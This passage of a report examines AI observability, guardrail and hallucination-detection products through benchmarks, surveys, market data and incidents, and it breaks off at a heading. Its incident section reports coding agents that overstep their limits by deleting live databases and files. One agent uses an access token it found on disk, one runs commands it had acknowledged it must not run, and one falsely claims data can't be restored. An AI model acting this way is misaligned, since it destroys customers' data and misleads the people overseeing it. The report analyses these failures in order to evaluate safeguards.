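Locating a failure can be much harder in longer traces. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older model, on 143 TRAIL traces with about 32 spans each. GPT-4o never identified the exact step and came within two steps on only 18% of the traces. Always choosing the middle step would have been exactly right on 10% of the information-search traces and 3% of the coding ones. A text-based method that had looked slightly promising on Who&When also did worse than this guess on TRAIL.

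Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o. One judge in HALUCHECK scored 76%, but the errors were synthetic. A leading general-purpose model scored highest on *CatchBench*'s test of locating errors, but eight judges' scores were too close to separate with 126 cases. A company choosing between tracing products would need a larger test.

Failure attribution also requires a trace that is already known to have failed. The insurer has 100,000 traces a month, and most have no label showing whether they failed. A rule, a detector or a complaint would have to flag the trace with the extra zero before any of these methods could locate the error.

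### What laboratory tasks leave out

Real traffic includes cases that benchmark builders remove. Naik and colleagues dropped scenarios with several valid solutions because they made scoring unstable, but a clerk could handle many insurance claims in more than one acceptable way. A guardrail that allows only one sequence of tool calls could interrupt sound work on those claims. Benchmarks are also small compared with a month of requests. If guardrails spoiled 0.5% of 100,000 sound tasks a month, about 500 customers would be affected. Since that rate comes from only 2 cases in 429, the true number could be from about 130 to 1,700.

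Policies also change, unlike a benchmark's correct answers. Suppose the insurer starts requiring photographs for every claim above $2,000. Someone has to update the agent's instructions, the payment rule, the judge's prompt and the saved regression tests. If they miss the payment rule, the guardrail will keep approving payments under the old policy, much as the condition check in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* approved actions when an unlisted fact had changed. Outdated regression tests will count the new, correct behaviour as a failure.

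The tests also leave out the staff who work with the guardrails. The guardrails in *Guardian Agent Bench* pass persistent problems to a person, but the benchmark doesn't measure how long that person takes or how often they decide correctly. At a company, someone also adjusts the thresholds. Lin and colleagues suggest that resetting DreamGuard's thresholds with data from the deployer's own system could improve its results, and the jump in false alarms from 3.7% to 29.4% shows why a deployer would want to. But the person who adjusts them usually hears about false alarms from annoyed clerks and customers, and may not hear about a missed error for months. This pressures them to make the guardrail less sensitive, and once they do, its measured catch rate no longer applies.

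## Incidents and measurements from deployed systems

Failures at real companies involve things that laboratory tests leave out, such as forgotten access keys, contradictory web pages and staff who first hear of a mistake from a customer. Studying these failures can show which check might have prevented the harm and at what point, but it can't establish an error rate, because nobody counts the tasks that went well.

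### A refund that the airline's own page ruled out

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to the reply, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused it. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

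Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. The tribunal replied that customers have no reason to know which part of a company's website is accurate. So even if a deployer's system shows its sources, a link to the right document may not excuse a wrong answer.

Moffatt's screenshot was the evidence for what the chatbot wrote. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. Moffatt emailed the screenshot to the airline in February 2023, almost three months after the conversation. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Stored traces of the chatbot's conversations would have let the airline look for other customers who had received the same answer.

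A document check could have compared the reply with the linked page and blocked the reply before Moffatt read it. The check would have missed the error if the page had contained the same error.

The ruling doesn't establish that a language model wrote the reply, though people often cite this case as a hallucination. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT. If Air Canada's staff wrote the answer in advance, every customer who asked would have received it, so comparing repeated answers would not have revealed the error. One careful review of the stored replies before launch could have caught it.

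### Invented references in a government report

In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a report on the welfare system to the Australian government for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would refund part of the fee. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model to help produce the report.

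The fault was discovered from the published report itself. Before publication, either Deloitte or the ministry could have run a program to look up each reference in a library catalogue and search the judgment for the quotation. Such a program would not detect a real paper that fails to support the sentence citing it. Detecting that requires a document check with access to the paper, or a person who reads it.

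### Agents that deleted live data

Checking an agent's wording is less useful when its mistake is an action. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, an online programming service. The agent deleted the application's live database even though Lemkin had told it to make no more changes. It then falsely told him that he couldn't restore the data.

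Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. This would protect customers' data from an agent that had access only to a development database, but not from one that had a legitimate reason to work on a live database. A hallucination detector might have caught the false statement about recovery, but only if it could look up which backups existed.

A similar accident in April 2026 left a more detailed record, because both the customer and its hosting company published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

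1. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate area for testing. It ran into a mismatch in login details.
2. To fix the mismatch, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company.
3. It searched for an access token, a key that lets software use a service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
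4. It sent Railway a deletion command with that token. The volume contained the live database, and Railway's software deleted it without asking for confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct newer bookings from payments, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing data. Railway eventually recovered it, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete.

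PocketOS had written safety rules for the agent, and Cursor's own instructions also warned against destructive actions, but neither could block a command. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause because the model generated it afterwards in response to a question. The command is much better evidence because it identifies the operation and the volume.

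Several checks could have changed the outcome:

| Check | When it acts | Effect on this deletion | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token without permission to delete storage | When the request reaches Railway | Refuses it | Damage that the token's permissions do allow |
| Approval by a person | Before the agent's command runs | Holds it, if the rule recognises the command as a deletion | A deletion inside a script that looks harmless |
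| Delayed deletion | After Railway accepts the request | Lets PocketOS undo it | An error that nobody notices before the delay ends, or new data written over old |
| Alert from an observability platform | After the command finishes | Tells staff sooner | The deletion itself |

Railway already had one of these checks, but only in its dashboard. Abdelwahab, the company's head of solutions, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. It has also delayed the deletion of backups, which had looked unavailable after the accident although the company kept separate copies elsewhere.

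The two accounts disagree about tokens. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and says that PocketOS had one with the widest access because Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. But the narrower tokens on that list limit where a token works, not which operations it can perform. If PocketOS had needed the token to manage domains for its live project, a token for that project might still have been able to delete the project's data. (Railway does offer finer permissions through a separate login method for outside applications.)

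A gateway between the agent and its approved tools might not have helped either. The agent sent its request straight to Railway's API with a token it had found on disk, so it could have bypassed the gateway. The API treated the request like one from any deployment script, which is a problem for guardrails that depend on recognising an agent. Prisma, which makes database software, now has its tools block the most destructive commands from "detected agents" until a person consents, but this check doesn't cover agents that the tools fail to detect. Prisma argues that better warnings aren't enough and that software should make the catastrophic action impossible to start.

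Tests before launch didn't prevent the accident. Crane quotes Railway's chief executive as replying, "We have evals for this." He also cites an earlier guardrail failure in Cursor. In December 2025, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how Cursor enforced Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict an agent to reading until a person approves its plan. A user had told the agent not to run anything, and the agent had acknowledged the instruction and then run more commands.

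In response, Railway steers agents towards a connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The fixed set prevents an agent from calling other operations, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab's claim that the set makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. The delay is a more convincing protection because it works even when every earlier judgement was wrong.

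Other reports from 2026 describe agents that caused damage faster than a person could react. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A limit on deletions could have stopped the agent early, but it would have had to count files rather than commands, because one command can delete an entire folder.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season. If the agent's task didn't require changing files, read-only access would have prevented this. Either way, a backup the agent couldn't reach would have preserved everything except any edits made since the last copy.

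### What collections of incidents count

Incident databases include many such cases, but they can repeat errors from the first reports. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" and the deletion of all backups, although Railway recovered the data from copies it still had. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces a news story that dates the deletion to Friday, 25 April, but 25 April was a Saturday. This case was heavily publicised and has two detailed accounts, so entries about obscure cases may well be less accurate.

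A collection may also include many incidents unrelated to the faults these products address. MIT publishes charts of the whole AI Incident Database, using categories that a language model assigned. About half the incidents are tagged "intentional". An insurer interested in honest mistakes would have to remove those, relying on a model's classification of people's intentions.

Incident collections also tend to favor failures that outsiders can easily notice. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented material, most often false citations. Lawyers have a strong motive to check an opponent's citations, the sources are usually public, and the judge may write a decision about what went wrong. None of this applies to the insurer's private promise of $50,000. A long list of legal cases could therefore reflect good detection in courts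 as much as unusually frequent errors by lawyers. The list also omits invented citations that nobody noticed or that lawyers corrected before filing.

Even people inside a company may not know about every AI system it has withdrawn. In a survey that Stacker describes, 77% of technical leaders but only 69% of business leaders said their organisation had withdrawn an AI communications system after launch. A collection of incidents based on business leaders' reports would miss some of the withdrawals that technical leaders remember.

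Security companies also collect incidents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* covers 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The cases are evidence that ordinary mistakes can be serious, and they may help a deployer think of rules it needs. They don't give a failure rate, because 188 cases could come from 10,000 agent tasks or 10 billion. Cyera sells products for controlling AI agents.

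ChatSee published more specific figures in July in *New Research Finds Enterprise AI Failures Are Shifting Beyond Hallucinations* (2026), based on more than 10,000 incidents. Hallucinations made up less than 10% of the failures, while 31.1% were escalation breakdowns, which concern how a system hands problems to a person. If these shares held at the insurer, a perfect hallucination detector would miss more than 90% of its agent's failures.

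That is not a safe assumption. SiliconANGLE's *ChatSee raises $6.5M to build 'failure memory' for enterprise AI agents* (2026) describes the company's collection as more than 10,000 examples in 157 categories, but not how ChatSee chose them, which companies they came from or how many tasks succeeded. A few customers with badly designed handovers could account for much of the 31.1%. ChatSee also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells software that records failures and their fixes so that agents can avoid repeating the failures. The market for that software is larger if most failures are not hallucinations.

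Hallucinations can fall as a share of all failures without becoming less common. Suppose a company's chatbot produces 300 hallucinations and 700 other failures in a year. The company then adds agents, and the next year it records 300 hallucinations and 3,700 other failures. The share falls from 30% to 7.5%, but just as many customers receive false statements.

The categories can also overlap, so the same event can suggest different products depending on how a reviewer labels it. If the insurer's agent reads $5,000, writes $50,000 and prepares a payment for that amount, a reviewer could record a hallucination, a reasoning failure or a bad tool call. If the agent should have passed the claim to a clerk, the error could also count as an escalation breakdown.

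Still, ChatSee's broader point fits the database deletions. Those agents did the damage by running commands, so a detector that checked only their final answers would have run too late.

### Measurements in use

Field audits avoid some of these problems because researchers choose the questions and count the right answers as well as the wrong ones. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that answered from legal databases. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, although their makers had promoted them as a remedy for invented citations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

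For comparison, GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated on 43% of the questions. The gap between GPT-4 and the legal tools suggests that document search helped. It doesn't measure the effect of a detector or a guardrail, because no tool was tested both with and without one. Some questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates may not match those in a law firm's daily work.

These products have changed since 2024. In October 2025, the testing firm Vals AI reported that four newer AI tools had scored higher overall than a group of lawyers on legal research questions. The earlier audit did not compare tools with people. But the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters weren't among the four, so the results don't show how much those had improved.

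In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians examined 12,999 sentences in AI-generated notes of medical consultations and judged 1.47% of them hallucinated. The notes also omitted 3.45% of the information the clinicians checked for, and a document check would not find those omissions. The researchers reduced the number of serious errors by changing the prompts and workflow. But the study compared ways of writing the notes, using staged consultations, and didn't test a separate product that checks notes in a working clinic.

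Vendors of these products also publish before-and-after accounts. *Evaluating our AI Guard application to improve quality and control cost*, by Mola, Guo and Potts, describes a case in which Datadog's guardrail, AI Guard, flagged a request for help with mathematics as unsafe. Engineers followed the trace and found that the classifier had mistaken Python code in the model's explanation for an attack. Mola, Guo and Potts report that adjusting the classifier's weighting fixed the false alarm without lowering recall.

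This is a believable example of a trace helping someone repair a check. Mola and colleagues also credit Datadog's observability platform with cutting investigations "from days to minutes" and saving more than a month of development. However, they don't publish the guardrail's recall or false positive rate, and there was no comparison group of engineers using another tool. Faster investigations also don't show that the company found more of its faults.

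There appears to be no published field study that isolates the effect of an observability platform, a guardrail or a hallucination detector on harm to a deployer's customers. The incidents show where a check could have worked, and the audits show how often some systems were wrong, but neither shows how many customers these products have protected.

### When an alert reaches a person

Many of the checks end with a decision by a person, who may have little time and a persuasive machine-written summary to work from. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), Amazon's Kiro team describes an alarm in its own operations at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when replies from an AI model were stalling partway through. An agent investigated, and 13 minutes and 35 seconds later the ticket contained a diagnosis, the evidence for it and a recommended next step.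 The engineer on call then had to read this and decide what to do.

The arrangement limits what the agent can break. According to Somarouthu, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, and the team can put controls on the other 3.1%. PocketOS lost its database to a single call, so those controls matter more than the high share of reads.

The engineer is also a weaker check on the agent than it seems. An engineer who investigates an alarm from the beginning may find evidence that the agent overlooked, but has less reason to look for it after reading a finished brief in which the agent has already ruled out the other explanations. A single successful night can't show how often an engineer would notice that such a brief was wrong.

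An experiment with radiologists suggests that wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from about 82% to 46%.

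The radiologists had the image in front of them, just as the insurer's clerk could have the policy, but that wasn't enough to protect them from a wrong suggestion. The experiment doesn't show how often insurance clerks would be misled, and their task would be easier if the screen showed $5,000 beside $50,000. But the result is a reason for the insurer to hide the agent's recommendation until the clerk has looked up the limit, at least for large payments.

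By contrast, people who get too many warnings dismiss them. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of those overrides may have been correct, since a warning about a known side effect can be irrelevant to a particular patient. A high override rate at the insurer could similarly mean that the guardrail is too sensitive or that the clerks have stopped reading its alerts. The insurer would have to review a sample of the overridden alerts to find out which.

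Alerts can sometimes help people make fewer errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied an OpenAI model that reviewed clinicians' decisions at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The tool marked possible problems as green, yellow or red, and interrupted the clinician only for serious ones. Across 39,849 patient visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it.

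Penda's software was checking people's work, which is the reverse of the insurer's situation. Still, the result shows that frequent alerts don't always lead to fatigue. Penda's managers had also coached clinicians and encouraged them to act on the alerts, so the result reflects both the software and that effort. Patients' own reports of how they felt didn't differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI took part in the research.

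People also make mistakes that a simple program would catch. The Air Canada ruling lists Moffatt's two fares as C$794.98 and C$845.38, but gives their total as C$1,630.36 instead of C$1,640.36. Because of this error, it reduces a figure that Moffatt had calculated correctly. It also overstates the reduced fare for the first flight by C$10. With both errors corrected, the damages before interest and fees would have been C$670.88 instead of C$650.88. The insurer's clerks could make similar mistakes, so software should still compare the amounts after a clerk has approved a payment.

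## What companies buy, and whether the market makes AI safer

Companies already buy these products, although nobody seems to have measured how many customers the products protect. Surveys give a rough idea of who uses them and how, but most have a sponsor with something to sell, and a small change in a question's wording can change the answer a lot.

### Who uses them

In June 2026, the analyst firm HFS Research and QualiZeal, a company that sells software testing, surveyed 101 quality and technology leaders at US enterprises. According to HFS Research's *Reliable AI at scale requires trust engineering, not legacy QE*, 57% of the enterprises ran generative AI in production and 36% ran AI agents, but only 15% had built a testing method for AI. With 101 answers, the true share that had built one could be anywhere from 9% to 23%.

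All 101 leaders, including those whose generative AI was not yet in production, answered HFS Research's question about who is accountable for AI quality. Only 8% said that nobody was clearly accountable, and another 29% said that several teams shared the job without a single owner. HFS Research nevertheless adds the two groups together and writes that 37% of enterprises run AI in production with no function accountable for its quality. Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) changes this to 37% of the enterprises that run AI in production.

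Sharing the job may not be so bad. Sekuj (2026), in *New Monte Carlo Research*, describes a survey of 260 engineers and managers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, sponsored by Monte Carlo, which sells observability software. Where the engineering team alone was accountable for agents, 63% of engineers had discovered an agent using data or systems that they hadn't known about. Where engineers and managers explicitly shared responsibility, 39% had. Careful companies may simply be more likely to do both things well. (Sekuj also gives the 63% figure for a different group, engineers who thought their organisation had deployed agents too fast, so one of the two may have the wrong label.)

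The largest survey of the three comes from LangChain, the maker of the LangSmith platform. For LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, 1,340 people answered a public questionnaire in late 2025. Most worked in technology and about half worked at companies with fewer than 100 people. LangChain's own users were probably more likely than others to see the questionnaire. The three surveys give very different impressions of how common observability is:

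| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 1,340 people, mostly in technology | Some form of observability for agents | 89% |
| LangChain | The same people | Traces of individual steps and tool calls | 62% |
| LangChain | The same people | Evaluation of live traffic | 37% |
| HFS Research | 101 US leaders | Infrastructure monitoring, such as Datadog or Splunk | 59% |
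| HFS Research | The same leaders | A dedicated platform for validating AI | 24% |
| Sekuj | Engineers at large organisations | Systems that are easy to trace from end to end | 47% |

The insurer could truthfully count itself among the 89% even if it kept only response times and error codes. To find the $50,000 promise in its records, it would have to be among the 62% and also store the text. To find the promise without waiting for a complaint, it would need something like the evaluation of live traffic that 37% reported. In Monte Carlo's survey, 52% of the engineers said they learned of failures from complaints.

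*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is a study led from the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers collected 306 survey responses, kept the 86 that described agents in production or in a pilot, and interviewed the developers of 20 deployed systems. They have no product to promote, but their funders include Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, and some of them work for IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

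Human review was the most common way to check agents' output, used by 74% of survey respondents, while 52% used model judges and 42% used rules. Only 31 people answered this question, so the true share using human review could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. Developers also limited their agents' autonomy, and 68% of the agents ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened. Some of the interviewed teams gave agents read-only access or had them work through an interface that hid the live system. Teams with model judges sent experts the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest.

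One of those teams had an agent that helps clinicians get approval from health insurers. Pan and colleagues found that the team learned of errors only through their consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. This is a problem for any product meant to improve through feedback. The study's data are from April to November 2025, so its numbers may be out of date. Pan and colleagues advise against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

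The surveys contain less information about guardrails. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), which covers 1,100 developers and other professionals, 60% said that they block agents from making unapproved changes to a system. The article doesn't explain how. Withholding the necessary permission does block an agent, but some respondents may have meant an instruction in the prompt, which was the only block PocketOS had when it lost its database.

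A study of source code suggests that some of these blocks have gaps. Dai, Openja and Shin (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined the code, settings, tests and documentation of 157 open-source agent projects. They found that the projects had only partial protection against high-risk actions and did not consistently limit the model's influence across all the ways an agent could act. Code is better evidence of a safeguard than a survey answer, but the finding doesn't apply directly to live systems because a company may add its own restrictions when it deploys such a project.

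None of these surveys gives a separate figure for hallucination detectors.

### Three forecasts for 2028

The research firm Gartner expects much wider use of observability tools by 2028. Its *Market Guide for AI Evaluation and Observability Platforms* (Bhat, 2026) forecasts that 60% of engineering teams will use such platforms by then, up from 18% in 2025. In March, Gartner (2026) forecast that investment in observability for language models would reach 50% of generative AI deployments by 2028, up from 15%. In May, Gartner (2026) forecast that 40% of organisations that deploy AI would have dedicated observability tools by 2028.

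These forecasts can all be right, because the first counts teams, the second deployments and the third organisations. A few large companies with many teams could push the share of teams well above the share of organisations. Comparing the 15% in one forecast with the 60% in another would suggest a fourfold rise that Gartner did not predict.

The published summaries of Gartner's forecasts don't explain how Gartner arrived at them. Splunk, which sells an observability platform, gives Gartner's market guide away to potential customers. The download page includes Gartner's standard warning that its publications are opinions and not statements of fact.

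### Who is buying the sellers

Acquisitions are firmer evidence of demand, because the buyers risk their own money. The database company ClickHouse bought the AI observability startup Langfuse in January 2026, as Deichmann, Klingen and Rawert (2026) announced in *Langfuse joins ClickHouse*. ClickHouse announced the same day that it had raised $400 million at a valuation of $15 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Database maker ClickHouse raises $400M, acquires AI observability startup Langfuse* (2026).

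Orrick's *Open-source LLM Observability* (2026), a notice from Langfuse's law firm, reports that Langfuse has more than 2,000 paying customers and that 63 of the 500 largest US companies use it. A company would probably count as a user even if only one team used it. The notice also reports 26 million installations a month, but this isn't a count of users, because automated build systems can install the same software many times a day.

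The security company CrowdStrike has sought to buy both guardrail and observability companies. In September 2025, it announced that it intended to buy Pangea, which makes guardrails (CrowdStrike, 2025). On 3 November 2026, it announced plans to buy Fiddler, an observability company, and Dreadnode, which finds weaknesses in AI systems by simulating attacks (CrowdStrike, 2026). The reported price for Fiddler and Dreadnode together is $495 million (Deutscher, 2026). Fiddler accounts for roughly $400 million of that, according to a Chinese news story that cites the Wall Street Journal (CBINEWS, 2026). A day after the announcement, Alspach (2026) still described both deals as planned.

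Fiddler's platform records what agents do. According to CBINEWS, developers can also use it to compare combinations of models and settings before launch and to trace a bad output back to the step that produced it. Once an agent is live, Fiddler's own models filter prompts and outputs, and the company says this adds less than 80 milliseconds of delay. That would be fast enough to check every message, but the figure doesn't measure what share of bad messages the filters catch.

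A high acquisition price shows that the buyer expects the product to attract customers, but it doesn't show that the product catches errors. The buyer may also want the product for other reasons. CrowdStrike mainly protects companies from attackers, so it may care less about errors that no attacker caused. ClickHouse sells software for storing and searching data, so it can make money from traces even if nobody reads them.

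### Demand from the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep records whether or not they see a benefit. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Under Article 26, a deployer of such a system has to monitor how it works, assign people to oversee it and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer finds a serious incident, it has to inform the system's provider and the authorities. A company could write its own software for this, but buying a platform is often easier.

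These duties have not started yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The delay gives sellers more time to prepare and makes buying less urgent. In the HFS survey, 35% of the leaders said that their organisation already measured evidence of compliance with rules such as the AI Act.

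The Act won't create demand everywhere. Its high-risk list includes setting prices and assessing risk for life and health insurance, but not handling claims for burst pipes, so it probably doesn't cover the insurer's agent. For most systems, the Act says what the logs are for but not which fields they must contain, so some companies may buy the cheapest archive that satisfies a regulator.

### Will buyers pay for fewer failures?

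Surveys and takeovers show that a market exists, but not whether it makes AI safer. Mawby and Landes argue in BlueDot's proposal that it can make AI safer, and Marius Hobbhahn makes a related argument in *The case for AGI safety products*. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models and is now also building products that monitor and control coding agents.

Their arguments share four premises: buyers will pay to reduce failures, revenue shows what works, products spread faster than research papers, and the lessons carry over to more capable AI. Hobbhahn is most concerned with the last. Hobbhahn defines "AGI" as AI that can carry out safety research projects that would take a human expert six months or more, and the products are worthwhile only if they make that kind of system safer.

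The first premise has the most support. Mawby and Landes admit that safety products can be hard to sell, but they think founders can find this out by trying. Hobbhahn compares AI safety with computer security, which accounts for about 5–10% of spending on information technology. The share for AI safety could be much lower if alignment is easy, or much higher if safety becomes the only thing holding AI back.

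Founders have already built observability products, and Stack Overflow's chart of tools for observability, prompts and evaluation has 34 entries. This weakens Mawby and Landes's claim that a new founder can make a large difference, at least in observability. They would reply that a crowded market can still lack a good product. Online payments had existed since the 1990s, but Stripe, which started in 2010, made them easy for developers to add. However, developers could tell within an afternoon that Stripe was easier to use, while the quality of an observability tool may be harder to judge.

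Judging a detector's accuracy takes a buyer much longer. Suppose the insurer tests two detectors on 500 labelled answers, of which 2%, or 10, are faulty. One detector has a true recall of 90% and the other 70%. If their misses are independent, the worse detector will catch at least as many of the 10 faults as the better one about 19% of the time. To find 100 faults, the insurer would have to label about 5,000 answers, which would cost about $25,000 at $5 per answer. Few buyers are likely to do that for every product on their list.

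In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof argued that used-car buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars have less reason to sell them. Similarly, a vendor that spends a million dollars on better recall may not be able to charge for it if customers can't see the improvement, while a rival that spends the money on a better dashboard can show every customer the result.

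Outside testers could help, and could spread the cost of labelling over many buyers. Mawby and Landes include audits and insurance in their list of products, and Hobbhahn mentions a company that writes standards for AI risks and insures against them. An insurer that pays for an AI system's mistakes has reason to find out which checks work. But only 14% of the leaders in the HFS survey reported using an external audit or assessment to test their AI.

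### Does revenue show what works?

Mawby and Landes write that "revenue is a reality check." Researchers can spend years on a bad idea as long as they can persuade grantmakers, but a company whose product nobody wants runs out of money. The failure is at least clear, and others can learn from it.

Revenue does show what customers want. Whether it shows what protects them depends on which errors they notice. Compare the detector from the earlier example with an invented rival on the same 10,000 answers:

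| | First detector | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that clerks have to review | 1,160 | 100 |
| Flags that are correct | 16% | 60% |
| Faults caught | 180 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Faults that reach customers | 20 | 140 |

The insurer's clerks would see the results in the first two rows every day, and they would much prefer the rival. Nobody would see the result in the last row unless the insurer reviewed a sample of the answers that had passed. The insurer might well renew its contract with the rival, which misses 70% of the faults, and cancel the other. That might even be the right choice if each fault cost little, but the insurer would be making it without the most important figure, which is how many faults each detector misses.

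Published test results would fill in the missing row, but vendors usually produce those results themselves. Good vendors have some reason to invite independent tests, though the others can cite their customer lists instead.

Mawby and Landes reply that researchers have bad incentives too, such as pleasing grant makers and getting papers into prestigious conferences. That is fair, since academic papers have also reported high scores on badly built benchmarks. Hobbhahn adds that a company gets access to large amounts of real-world data that outside researchers would struggle to obtain. Datadog's engineers used such data to fix a false alarm, but false alarms are errors that customers report. A vendor learns much less from real traffic about the faults its product misses, unless somebody pays to look for them.

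### Do products spread faster than papers?

A company can buy a product without understanding the research behind it. Mawby and Landes see this as a large part of the appeal, because it makes safety a budget decision, which big organisations know how to make. They also argue that governments can require safety measures once companies can buy them, and the AI Act's logging duties fit that idea reasonably well. Langfuse reached 2,000 paying customers within about three years of its founding. Companies that use closed models have no comparable way to adopt the better research probes.

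Mawby and Landes's historical examples are less convincing. Volvo gave away its patent for the three-point seat belt, and WhatsApp added encryption to a product that people already used. Both companies chose to protect people at some cost to themselves, and they could do so because they were already large, so the examples don't show that a startup can grow by selling safety. Mawby and Landes also mention about $190 billion of venture capital for AI in 2025, but that went to AI companies of every kind. The price for Fiddler is better evidence that investors in this market can get their money back.

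Another concern is that a company that finds a better detector may keep the method secret. Mawby and Landes answer that secret research is better than research that never happens. Their argument holds only if startups bring new people into the field. If startups mostly hire researchers who would otherwise have published, the field loses papers. Langfuse is a partial counterexample to the concern about secrecy, since its software was open source before the sale and its founders promised to keep it open source.

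The most serious objection is that the products could help spread risky AI. In the comments under *The case for AGI safety products*, a reader considering building safety monitors worried that they would in practice be "things that make AI more reliable for using in a commercial context". Without such monitors, companies might deploy less AI because they know it makes mistakes.

How much extra use it would take to cancel out the benefit depends on the check's recall. If a check stops a share $r$ of harmful errors, the total number still falls as long as

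$$\frac{\text{uses after}}{\text{uses before}} < \frac{1}{1-r}$$

With a recall of 90%, the insurer would harm more customers than before only if it used its agent more than ten times as much. With a recall of 50%, doubling the use of the agent would cancel the benefit. This assumes that every error is equally harmful, which may not hold if the insurer also starts to trust the agent with larger claims.

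The calculation changes if the check catches only the kind of error that people would have noticed anyway. Suppose that 100,000 requests produce 20 obvious errors and 5 that nobody notices, such as wrongly rejected claims that customers don't dispute. A detector catches 18 of the obvious errors and none of the others. Because it sees fewer errors, the insurer uses the agent five times as much. Obvious errors still fall from 20 to 10, but hidden ones rise from 5 to 25, so the total rises from 25 to 35.

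The evidence on whether companies behave like this is mixed. In LangChain's survey, about a third of respondents named quality as the main barrier to putting agents into production, so a product that improved quality should lead to more deployment. Gartner made this a selling point in its March forecast, where one of its analysts warned that without observability and explainable AI, companies will have to keep generative AI "restricted to low risk, internal, or noncritical tasks". But other companies haven't waited for better checks. In Monte Carlo's survey, 64% of respondents said that their organisation had deployed agents faster than its teams felt prepared to support them.

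Someone on Apollo's side agreed in the same comments that good monitors may make commercial AI more useful. But they argued that monitors are unlikely to advance the most capable models, because hundreds of people at the leading AI companies already work on that full-time, and that faster coding outside those companies does very little harm. The reader answered that useful products also make it more profitable to develop the underlying models. Neither had data on how large that effect is. More use of AI isn't bad in itself for the insurer's customers, since a well-checked agent could make fewer mistakes than clerks do.

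### Do the lessons carry over to more capable AI?

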